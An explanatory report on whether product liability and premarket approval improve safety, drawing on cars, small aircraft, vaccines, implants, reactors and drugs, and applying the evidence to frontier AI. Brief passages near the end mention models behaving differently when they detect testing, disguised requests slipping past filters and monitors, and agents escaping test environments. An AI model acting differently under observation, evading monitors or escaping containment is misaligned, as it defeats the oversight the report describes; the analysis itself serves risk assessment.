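In theory, a company that expects to pay for harm takes more care, but it might instead raise prices, abandon the product, or avoid research that could lead to lawsuits. Economists have looked for these effects mainly in cars, small aircraft, vaccines and medical devices, where there are enough accidents or lawsuits to study.

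### Does liability add anything to reputation and regulation?

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that liability does little to make widely sold products safer. A carmaker whose cars catch fire loses customers and attracts the safety regulator's attention even if nobody sues. Liability helps only with precautions that customers and regulators would have missed. The legal costs also exceed what victims receive.

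Part of their evidence is a study of American motor vehicles by John Graham. He looked for a link between the growth of liability and road deaths from 1950 to 1988, and found no effect he could distinguish from chance. He also examined five safety problems, including the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto, which could rupture and catch fire in a collision. Lawsuits hastened some of the improvements, but Graham judged that other pressures, such as bad publicity, would eventually have produced all of them. That is hard to know, because the lawsuits generated some of the publicity. Even if he was right, many more people could have died before the improvements were made.

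Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) reply in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that these studies measure what happened when courts moved from negligence to stricter liability, not what would happen if customers could not sue at all. If Polinsky and Shavell's view prevailed, someone burned by a faulty toaster would have no claim even against a reckless manufacturer, and no study has tested how safe toasters would be under that rule. Goldberg and Zipursky also cite interviews from 1983 in which executives of large firms said that liability influenced their designs more than regulation or reputation did, but often gave them no clear direction.

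The reply is right about what the studies measured. Polinsky and Shavell also accept that the case for liability is stronger when a company harms strangers, such as fishermen after an oil spill, because strangers cannot punish it by buying from a competitor. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be strangers, and frontier developers face much less regulation than carmakers. Market pressure and regulation, which may make liability redundant for cars, are therefore weaker for AI.

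### Tort reform and accidental deaths

Many American states passed laws in the 1980s and 1990s that limited lawsuits or damages. Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, compared accidental death rates across states and years from 1981 to 2000, excluding road accidents and adjusting for factors such as income, age and alcohol consumption. They associate the reforms with about 24,000 fewer deaths on balance. They argue that lower liability costs made medicines, safety equipment and doctors cheaper or easier to find, and that people took more care because they expected less compensation.

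This result is fragile. The apparent benefit of product liability reform disappeared when Rubin and Shepherd allowed each state to have its own long-term trend in deaths. Another version of their analysis implies that restricting the interest added to damages cut accidental deaths by more than half, which is very hard to believe. State reforms are also a poor test of whether liability affects product design, since a manufacturer that sells the same ladder in 50 states is unlikely to redesign it when one state changes its law.

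The same economists, Rubin and Shepherd, found the opposite for road deaths. In *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths* (2006), they attribute about 7,500 additional deaths to the reforms.

*Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2012) found that accidental deaths fell after states restricted joint and several liability, the rule that lets a victim collect the full damages from any one of several responsible parties. The drop fits the idea that potential injurers took more care, possibly because a careless company could no longer leave a richer defendant to pay its share. If so, the proposal to make all frontier developers jointly liable for one another's catastrophes could make some developers less cautious, unless the others could monitor them.

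### Small aircraft before and after 1994

Product liability cost American makers of small aircraft $24 million in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. The rate of fatal accidents kept falling, but more slowly. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, argue that liability made flying more dangerous by making new aircraft expensive. They attribute a 90 per cent fall in sales to liability, and estimate that an older fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent between 1981 and 2000. Some pilots turned to homebuilt aircraft, which have more accidents. But high interest rates and fuel prices also hurt sales in the early 1980s, so liability probably does not explain the whole decline.

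In 1994, when the general aviation industry sold only 928 aircraft, Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft more than 18 years old. Cessna, which had stopped making small aircraft because of lawsuits, soon resumed production, and output across the industry rose substantially.

*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) used the 18-year limit to study safety in a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. It found that an aircraft became less likely to have an accident once its manufacturer was no longer liable. Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, puts the reduction at about 13.6 per cent. Owners flew the exempt aircraft less often, especially at night, and pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

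Manufacturers had built the exempt aircraft at least 18 years earlier, so they could not change the original design after 1994. The study therefore isolates the behaviour of owners and pilots who lost the right to sue, and does not show that liability makes manufacturers careless. Users of a chatbot might likewise check its medical advice more carefully if they could not claim compensation, but the victims of an engineered virus would have no similar chance to protect themselves.

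### Why vaccine makers left the American market

In 1974 a federal appeals court upheld damages against the drug company Wyeth for a baby who developed polio after taking an oral vaccine, because nobody had warned her parents of the risk. Several companies stopped making vaccines during the 1970s, partly because they feared lawsuits, but also because vaccines earned much less than other drugs.

The crisis involved the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, known as DPT. In 1982 a television documentary blamed its whooping-cough component for brain damage in children. Lawsuits against manufacturers rose from an average of two a year from 1978 to 1980 to 217 a year from 1985 to 1987, according to a study by Richard Manning that Polinsky and Shavell summarise.

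Two of the vaccine's three American manufacturers withdrew from the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, health officials told doctors to postpone booster doses. By 1986 the company was charging $11.40 a dose, including about $8 for liability costs. Congress created the no-fault compensation scheme that year.

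Manning found that the whooping-cough vaccine had become no safer despite the lawsuits. However, his lawsuit data ended in 1987, and a new vaccine takes years to develop and license. Japan had introduced a version with fewer side effects in 1981, but American regulators did not approve one for infants until the 1990s. Later research also cast doubt on most of the claims of brain damage. If the vaccine had not caused the injuries, no redesign could have prevented them, and the lawsuits mainly made the vaccine scarce and expensive. The same could happen to a useful AI system if juries blamed it for harm that would have occurred anyway.

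### Research spending and new products

Liability can encourage research as well as discourage it, because safer products lead to fewer claims. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. Companies with moderate liability costs spent more on research than those with low costs, but at very high costs the effect reversed. At the average level, liability raised research spending relative to firm size by 15 per cent. The comparison cannot fully establish cause and effect, since inventive companies may face high liability costs because their products are new.

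Heavy liability did the most damage when it fell on companies that earned almost nothing from the risky product. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) describes how Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants broke apart inside patients. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of polymer for each implant, for a total revenue of a few thousand dollars. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it over $40 million.

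DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind, and other large suppliers did the same. In one survey, about 60 per cent of suppliers said they were unwilling to supply implant makers. Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants because their safety problems might have reduced demand. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36 per cent relative to the others. The suppliers' own patenting did not fall, so almost all the lost innovation was among their customers.

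Foreign implant makers, which had better access to other suppliers, cut their patenting less. This supports the paper's explanation, although patent counts don't measure how many of the lost inventions would have helped patients. In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implant. Patenting began to recover gradually four or five years later.

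Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found a milder response when patients sued the manufacturers themselves. They followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. During a major lawsuit, which lasted about seven years on average, the defendant became about 40 per cent less likely to apply to sell a new product of the same type. Its applications for other types of product did not fall, and those for the affected type began to recover in the second year after the lawsuit ended.

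Devices that firms introduced during and after the lawsuits also appeared safer, since a smaller share of their reported problems involved injury or death. This measure is imperfect because nobody knew how many patients used each device. Still, the finding is some of the best evidence that lawsuits can improve designs without driving manufacturers out of business.

### Why catastrophes leave so little evidence

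Catastrophes are too rare to study this way. Five developers like the one in the running example would have a 99 per cent chance of getting through 20 years without a catastrophe, or 99.5 per cent if liability halved the risk. Twenty years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence of whether liability worked.

To have a four-in-five chance of detecting that halving by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need enough data to expect about 46 catastrophes without liability and 23 with it. The five developers would take about 92,000 years to cause 46. Researchers could count smaller accidents instead, but they would have to assume that the same precautions also prevent catastrophes. Liability also affects what companies report, so known accidents might fall only because companies disclose fewer of them.

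Economists have estimated how much the Price-Anderson liability cap subsidizes nuclear reactor owners, but their estimates do not fill this gap. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year, inferring the cost of larger accidents from insurance premiums for smaller ones. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000.

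The answer depends mostly on the assumed chance of an accident that has never happened in the United States. If a $100 billion reactor accident has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year, the losses above the current $16.3 billion liability cap average $837,000 a year. At 1 in 10,000, they average $8.4 million. If the reactor's owner could pay only $30 billion, the cap would account for just $13.7 billion of the victims' unpaid losses. The other $70 billion would go unpaid even without the cap, because the owner would have run out of money.

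Such estimates can indicate whether the cap makes nuclear electricity much cheaper, but not whether it makes operators less careful, because they start from an assumed accident rate and do not measure how that rate would change without the cap.

### Would AI developers behave like implant makers or their suppliers?

Chatbot companies have changed their products after lawsuits. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after Adam Raine's family sued it in August 2025. That October, Character.AI said it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. But federal regulators had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September, and California was passing a law on them, so, as with the Pinto, it is hard to tell how much the lawsuits contributed.

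A frontier developer resembles DuPont when it sells a general-purpose model to thousands of businesses. Suppose a clinic pays $50,000 a year to use the model, and a lawsuit over one bad diagnosis would cost $5 million to defend, as much as the clinic would pay in 100 years. The developer might stop serving clinics, even if the model helped far more patients than it harmed. In their implant study, Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this could happen, especially if many of the businesses using the technology are small and likely to go bankrupt after an accident.

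Trout's proposal to make the developer solely liable for certain accidents could make developers more likely to withdraw their models from the market. Congress did the reverse for implants when it protected suppliers such as DuPont from liability. But DuPont had no part in designing the jaw implants, whereas a developer can often make its model safer for everyone who uses it. Protecting developers the same way would remove a reason to do so.

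The comparison with DuPont is also weaker for catastrophes. DuPont could stop supplying implant makers because they brought in a tiny fraction of its revenue. An AI developer cannot avoid the risk of a cyberattack or an engineered virus by dropping one group of customers, because the danger comes from the general abilities it sells to all of them. It would have to improve its safeguards, delay the model or leave the business. Its position is closer to that of the device makers, which slowed down and then seem to have produced safer designs. The developer might respond differently if its potential liability were many times its revenue, as Lederle's was.

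### Open-weight models and small firms

Developers of open-weight models would have more reason to withdraw. Because they may earn nothing from a download, even a small expected liability could persuade them to stop publishing. That would be beneficial if the models were dangerous enough, but researchers and small businesses that rely on free models would lose them.

Some users would switch to models from developers beyond the reach of American courts. If those models were less safe, liability could increase total risk, much as expensive new aircraft led some pilots to build their own.

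A small, judgment-proof firm might ignore the threat of a large award. But the same firm might have to close if a developer demanded proof of insurance before selling it access to a model. After Vitek's collapse, many of the remaining suppliers made similar demands of implant makers. Large companies can meet such conditions more easily, so heavy liability could leave fewer companies in the AI market.

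### Would developers test less?

An example shows when liability would discourage testing, as Ramakrishnan fears. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of containing a flaw that would cause $100 million of harm. A test that would find the flaw costs $500,000, and fixing it would cost $20 million. On average, testing and fixing would cost the developer $2.5 million and prevent $10 million of harm.

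If the developer does not test, and victims without access to test results win only one case in ten, its expected liability is $1 million, and it saves money by not testing. If courts treated the failure to test as careless and victims won four cases in ten, expected liability would rise to $4 million and the test would be worthwhile. The effect of liability on testing therefore depends largely on whether courts accept ignorance as a defence.

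Galasso and Luo's study of lawsuits against medical device makers provides some indirect evidence. They suggest that firms may delay new products until a lawsuit ends because a redesign could help prove that the old product was defective. People in the industry told them this was a real concern. In federal court, plaintiffs generally cannot use a later improvement to prove that a product was defective, but they can use it for some other purposes. This rule usually does not cover a company's tests and internal investigations.

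Galasso and Luo also found that reports of device problems made lawsuits more likely only when the public could see them. From 1999 to 2019, the Food and Drug Administration let makers of about 100 types of device file some reports in a database hidden from the public. Those reports were supposed to exclude deaths, so they may have been less likely to lead to lawsuits anyway. The finding also does not show that firms tested less, but it does suggest that a developer that publishes its accidents will face more lawsuits than one that does not.

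Legislators could make testing compulsory, as Ramakrishnan proposes, and could also keep some of investigators' findings out of court. American law already bars the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash from damages lawsuits, although victims can still use much of the underlying factual evidence. A similar rule for AI might make developers more candid with investigators. But if it also covered the facts, victims would lose the kind of evidence that supports much of the lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in.

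## How can anyone show that a disastrous failure is rare enough?

Using a product many times and counting the failures works for failures that happen fairly often. Showing that a disaster almost never happens can take an impossible number of trials, so the regulators of aircraft, reactors and medicines also rely on other kinds of evidence.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a product fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and the uses are independent, so that one failure makes another no more or less likely. The chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. A clean record rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, any value of p that would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. The limit is therefore where:

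e^(−pn) = 0.05, which gives pn ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 uses without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. To show that a machine fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for three billion hours without a failure, which is more than 300,000 years. They could run 10,000 copies for 34 years instead. If one copy failed along the way, they would need a total of about 4.7 billion hours.

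Very low failure rates matter when a product has many users. At a billion uses a day, a failure that happens once in 100 million uses will happen about ten times a day. A company that tested the product a million times before release would have a 99 per cent chance of never seeing that failure.

Driverless cars show how slowly this evidence builds up. Just over one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated for RAND that driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

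By September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. The company reported roughly 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, and such crashes are common enough to make this comparison meaningful. Its cars had also been in at least two fatal crashes, although other drivers seem to have caused both. With two events instead of none, the 3 in the formula becomes about 6.3, so the upper limit is about five fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The mileage was far too small to show that the cars prevent deaths.

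### Why software is especially hard to test

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, testers would wait 1.1 million years to see a failure if they ran one copy of the system, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

Programmers fix bugs as they find them, so Butler and Finelli of NASA also asked whether the rate of improvement could predict the final failure rate. Testing finds the easy bugs first, and each remaining bug takes longer to find. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent over the first few fixes. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000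 years.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. It showed that if all we know about a program is that it has run for some period without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail before it has run for the same period again. A thousand hours without failure is therefore little evidence that the program will run safely for the next million. A fix can also introduce a new and worse bug, so programmers need another long period without failures before they can trust the corrected version.

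A developer's good record is only limited evidence that its next product will be reliable enough. Suppose a company has used the same method for ten products, and all ten were reliable enough. By the formula Littlewood and Strigini use, the chance that the next one will be too is (n + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of past successes. Here that is 11 in 12, which leaves a 1-in-12 chance of missing the target. That is a poor basis for claiming a one-in-a-billion failure rate.

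Another idea is to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions outvote a faulty one. Both papers warn against relying on the versions to fail independently. Some inputs are difficult, and if one team gets one wrong, other teams probably will too. In experiments, extra versions improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found that their main conclusion still held. Faster computers could by then simulate far more hours of operation. But the more hours a company simulates, the more its claim depends on whether the simulation is realistic and whether the checking program detects wrong answers.

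### Aircraft

American rules require catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable". According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), this means that nobody expects the failure to happen during the operating life of all aircraft of that type. The corresponding probability is about one in a billion per flight hour.

The number came from rough assumptions. In the 1960s, British regulators assessing Concorde assumed that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that faulty systems caused a tenth of them, so they set a target of one per 10 million hours for all systems together. They later assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the target equally among them, giving a limit of one per billion hours for each. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a critical system that just met this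 standard would have about a one-in-ten chance of failing catastrophically somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

Manufacturers reach such numbers through redundancy. If each of three computers fails once in 1,000 hours, and the failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour once in a billion hours. Engineers can measure the failure rate of a single computer directly and calculate the combined rate from it. But if 1 per cent of the failures have a cause that disables all three computers, such as a fire or a shared design error, all three will fail together once in 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times as often.

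The FAA therefore requires more than the calculation. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks it is. The manufacturer must also look for causes that could disable several backups at once, including maintenance mistakes and leaking fluids. If experience suggests a failure can happen, a calculated probability below one in a billion does not satisfy the rule.

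The FAA treats software differently because a complex program can be in too many states to test them all. It looks at how the company developed the software: whether the requirements were complete, whether the code meets them, and whether the checks were stricter where a failure would do more harm. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the aviation software standard, which gives no guidance on using development data to predict failure rates because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

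Littlewood and Strigini object that there is little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices reduce failures. The FAA answers that aircraft approved this way have proved acceptably safe in service. That record is good evidence for airliners, which change gradually and fly millions of hours a year, although the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed that a manufacturer can badly misjudge how dangerous a failure is. A new technology has no service record to support the same argument.

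### Reactors

Nuclear engineers cannot wait for enough meltdowns to measure their frequency, so they calculate it from smaller failures. An event tree starts with a problem, such as a power cut, and follows what could happen next. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as the loss of backup power, and works backwards to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Probabilistic risk assessment combines these trees with data on how often each part fails.

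Suppose a reactor loses outside power once every 20 years, its backup generators all fail to start once in 1,000 attempts, and one time in ten the operators then fail to restore power soon enough. Multiplying the three gives a 1-in-200,000 chance each year of damage to the reactor core by this route. Analysts repeat the calculation for every route they can think of and add up the results.

These studies can change experts' minds. Before the first major American assessment, in 1975, experts believed a reactor would suffer core damage about once in 100 million years. The assessment's best estimate was once in 20,000 years, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. The assessment also found that small leaks and routine disturbances contributed more to the danger than the large pipe breaks that had worried designers most.

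The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has numerical safety goals to compare with such estimates. As Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) explain in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, reactor accidents should raise a nearby resident's risk of prompt accidental death by no more than 0.1 per cent, and a plant's operation should raise the risk of fatal cancer by no more than 0.1 per cent. About 50 in every 100,000 Americans die in accidents each year, according to figures in *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, so the first goal allows an added risk of about 1 in 2 million a year.

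Because deaths are hard to predict, the NRC also uses targets that are easier to calculate. Each reactor's chance of core damage should be below 1 in 10,000 per year, and its chance of a large early release of radiation should be below 1 in 100,000 per year. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, argues that a plant meeting these targets would be well within the health goals. Even so, if all 94 American reactors only just met the core-damage target, the country could expect about one core-damage accident a century.

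### Did the reactor predictions come true?

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compares predicted accident rates with the record of the world's first 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. At the predicted rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, about one core-damage accident would have been expected, but there were three to five, depending on whether the three meltdowns at Fukushima are counted separately. At the predicted rate of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, about 0.1 large releases of radiation would have been expected, but there were two to four.

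The core-damage record is weaker evidence against the predictions than it looks. If one accident was expected, the chance of three or more was about 8 per cent. The releases are harder to explain as bad luck, since the chance of two or more was about 0.5 per cent. But the predicted figure was for Western-style reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design. Excluding Chernobyl and counting Fukushima once leaves one release, and the chance of at least one was about 10 per cent.

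Siu and colleagues object that such comparisons treat all reactors as identical and ignore improvements made after each accident. Estimates from the worldwide accident record range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 per reactor per year, while recent models of individual American boiling-water reactors range from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 12,500. The NRC is right that an old reactor on a tsunami coast is a poor guide to a modern one in Ohio. It also accepts that a large gap between the record and the models should make analysts re-examine their models.

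A fault tree's greatest weakness is what analysts leave out of it. They developed detailed models of fires only after a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a campaign group, complains that analysts assume plants always follow safety requirements, although inspectors report more than a thousand violations a year. The NRC deals with this partly by refusing to base decisions on the numbers alone. It also requires safety margins and several layers of protection in case the calculation is wrong.

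### Medicines

Drug trials are usually too small to find rare side effects. If 3,000 patients take a new drug and none suffers liver failure, the risk could still be 1 in 1,000 under the 3/n rule. At that rate, ten million later patients would suffer about 10,000 cases. The 1976 swine flu vaccine caused about one extra case of a nerve disorder per 100,000 vaccinations, so a trial would have needed around 300,000 people to be 95 per cent sure of including even one such case. It would have needed many more to show that the vaccine was the cause, because the disorder also occurs without it.

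Surveillance after sale can reveal rare harms that trials are too small to confirm, as it did with RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in babies. In trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed a dangerous folding of the bowel, compared with one of about 4,600 who received a placebo. That difference could easily have been chance. American regulators approved the vaccine in August 1998. By July 1999 a national reporting system had received 15 reports of the condition, and health officials suspended vaccination. Later research put the risk at roughly 1 in 10,000. The developers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants.

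Doctors' and patients' reports of suspected side effects are not enough to measure a drug's risk, because many cases go unreported and some would have happened without the drug. Researchers therefore check suspicious patterns against insurance claims and medical records, which also show how many people took the drug without harm. They can find a danger this way that no affordable trial would reveal, but only after it has harmed some people, so the method cannot protect anyone from a catastrophe that happens all at once.

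### Why AI models are harder to assess

AI developers can run millions of tests cheaply, but the 3/n rule requires independent trials that resemble real use. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 dangerous questions, asks each one 3,000 times and gets no harmful answer. If the wording of a question largely determines the answer, the evidence is closer to 1,000 independent trials than to three million. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 3 in 1,000 questions, rather than the one in a million that three million independent trials would support.

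*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of easy questions, illustrates this. It tested 18 models on 544 questions, arranged in groups of four similar ones. A typical question asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When success required answering all four questions in a group correctly four times each, the average success rate of those five fell to 85.8 per cent.

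The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered correctly on one try 97.8 per cent of the time. If its errors had been independent, it would have answered the same question correctly four times in a row in about 91 per cent of cases. It did so in 97.5 per cent, because it got nearly all the questions consistently right and a few consistently wrong. Repeating a question therefore revealed little new, but changing it revealed more. Among the best 12 models, most groups of four variants with any failure had only one question that the model ever got wrong.

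Different companies' models also shared weaknesses. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version of a question. A company that used a second developer's model to check the first would face the same problem as engineers who have two teams write the same program, because both versions can fail on the same input. These results do not measure an ordinary failure rate, since Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Individual human testers answered about 91 per cent of the original questions correctly. But the benchmark does show that a model can score highly on one attempt and still have failures that a careful operator would need to know about.

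Real use also changes in ways that tests do not. Attackers deliberately search for failures, unlike the weather that aircraft parts face. They try thousands of prompts and share the ones that work. A failure that would occur once in a billion random attempts can happen almost every time once somebody publishes the prompt that causes it. Over time, ordinary users also connect models to new tools and give them longer tasks. Models often pick up signs that they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests may differ from their behaviour in use. Evidence from testing one version of a model is also weaker evidence about the next version.

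Engineers also cannot draw a fault tree for the model itself, because a neural network has no parts with known failure rates. A reactor analyst, by contrast, knows how often a pump fails because thousands of similar pumps have run for years. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, advise designers of critical computer systems to keep the number of interacting components low enough to analyse, and large AI models are very far from meeting that standard.

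A fault tree could still cover the safeguards around a model, such as filters, monitoring and limits on what an agent can reach. Developers can measure how often each safeguard fails, but they can't multiply those rates to estimate how often all of them fail together. A request that an attacker has disguised well enough to pass the filter is probably also harder for the monitor to recognise.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

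Researchers have begun to estimate the chance of AI failures too rare to appear in ordinary tests. A model's answers to the same question vary, so a question it usually refuses might produce dangerous instructions once in a million tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, measure the probability of a dangerous answer to each question in a small sample. They then use the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest in a much larger sample.

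The prediction relies on a pattern from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. Suppose the worst of 100 questions produces a harmful answer once in 10^6 tries, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10^4. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in questions, the worst of 10,000 would produce a harmful answer about once in 460 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. A model that looked safe in a small test could therefore regularly give somebody harmful answers.

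When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider set of tests, their method underestimated the danger 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method. They also found that many questions that each carry a tiny risk can add up to a high overall risk.

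However, the researchers tested the method only on samples up to about 1,000 times larger than the original. Going from 90,000 questions to a billion would be a further increase of more than 10,000-fold, with nothing to confirm that the pattern continues. They also drew the small and large samples from the same source, and did not study attackers who learn from failed attempts. Their main misuse measure was the probability of a particular harmful text, which is easier to calculate than the chance that someone gets usable help.

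*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses similar statistics to calculate the chance that at least one future question will exceed a chosen danger level. If one question in a million does so, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one among a million independent questions. The experiment used 30 per cent of its 7,725 questions to make the forecast and the rest to check it, so the second group was little more than twice the size of the first. The experiment supports the method for similar questions, but hardly tests it at the scale of a popular chatbot.

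Forecasts like these seem most useful as warnings. A forecast that a model will soon produce dangerous instructions gives the developer good reason to delay release, but a forecast that it will almost never do so shows only that the danger is low for questions like those in the sample.

### What a numerical threshold could mean for AI

For scattered harm, a numerical limit could work much as it does for medicines. A regulator could require, for example, that a chatbot give dangerous medical advice in fewer than one in 100,000 health conversations. A developer could show this before release by running 300,000 realistic and varied test conversations without a failure. After release, a service with a billion uses a day would have three billion in three days, enough in principle to show a failure rate below one in a billion. In practice, somebody would have to recognise the failures, and a user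 who follows bad advice may never report what happened.

No such test exists for a single catastrophe. To confirm that the yearly risk was no higher than the running example's 1 in 10,000, five similar developers would have to operate for 6,000 years without a catastrophe. A court or regulator would also have no feasible way to test whether a model's risk was above the 1-in-20,000 level at which the $50 million precaution becomes worthwhile.

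A threshold for catastrophe would therefore have to apply to a judgement of the risk, and that judgement should include the chance that its reasoning is wrong. Littlewood and Strigini recommend stating one's confidence in a claim along with the claim. Suppose a developer argues that the yearly risk is one in a million, and experts are 90 per cent sure that the argument is sound. If it is unsound, they think the risk could be 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the developer's figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the chance that the argument is unsound, so more tests of the same kind would barely reduce it.

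Numerical targets can still be useful. Concorde's regulators started from rough guesses, and the resulting target still helped engineers decide where they needed backups. A target for AI could do the same if regulators combined it with a version of the FAA's rule against single failures, so that preventing a disaster never depended on one filter, employee or test environment alone. Littlewood and Strigini say that if too much doubt remains, the choice is to go without the system or to openly accept a less demanding requirement, as a political decision about acceptable risk.

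Regulators could also set limits on events that come before a catastrophe, as the NRC does with core damage. Suppose a developer's agents escape from their test environment once in ten years, and one escape in 1,000 would lead to a catastrophe. The yearly risk of catastrophe would then be 1 in 10,000. Frequent drills could show fairly quickly whether better containment had reduced the number of escapes, and a regulator could enforce a limit on escapes. The 1-in-1,000 figure would remain a guess and would need revising whenever the agents became more capable.

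## Should frontier AI models need approval before use, as drugs and aircraft do?

Premarket approval puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to sell a product, whereas under a system of lawsuits and recalls the company can go on selling until somebody shows that something is wrong. The difference matters most where the first serious failure could be catastrophic.

### Thalidomide and drug approval

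A 1938 American law required drug companies to submit evidence of safety, but a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the evidence was poor and kept sending the application back. She could not have proved that the drug was dangerous, because doctors did not link it to severe birth defects until late 1961. Thalidomide harmed an estimated 10,000 children around the world.

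Some Americans took thalidomide anyway. The company had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors, supposedly for research, and the doctors passed them on to about 20,000 patients. At least 17 American children were born with defects linked to the drug.

Congress dealt with both problems in 1962. A drug now needs the FDA's explicit approval, and the company must show that it works, not only that it is safe. The company must also submit a plan before it tests the drug on people. Trials usually start with a few dozen volunteers, move on to a few hundred patients and end with up to several thousand. The FDA can halt them at any point. It can then approve the drug, with or without conditions, refuse it or ask for more evidence. In 1998 it approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy but required doctors and patients to follow strict rules to prevent pregnancy. The FDA can also withdraw an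 approval if new dangers appear.

### Aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. It first agrees with the manufacturer on which rules apply and how the manufacturer will use calculations, ground tests and flight tests to show that the design meets them. The factory and every finished aircraft each need their own approval. Afterwards, the FAA can order repairs or ground the whole fleet.

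The FAA does not have enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check on its behalf. At Boeing, a few dozen FAA staff supervised about 1,500 people doing this work. The 737 MAX was a new version of a 1960s design, so Boeing applied to amend the existing certificate, and the review concentrated on what had changed.

One change was MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. It relied on one sensor at a time. FAA rules forbid a design in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe, but Boeing had rated an MCAS failure as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. The House Transportation Committee found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell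 the FAA. It later made MCAS much more powerful, and key FAA officials did not know this when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had a commercial reason to make the change look minor, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

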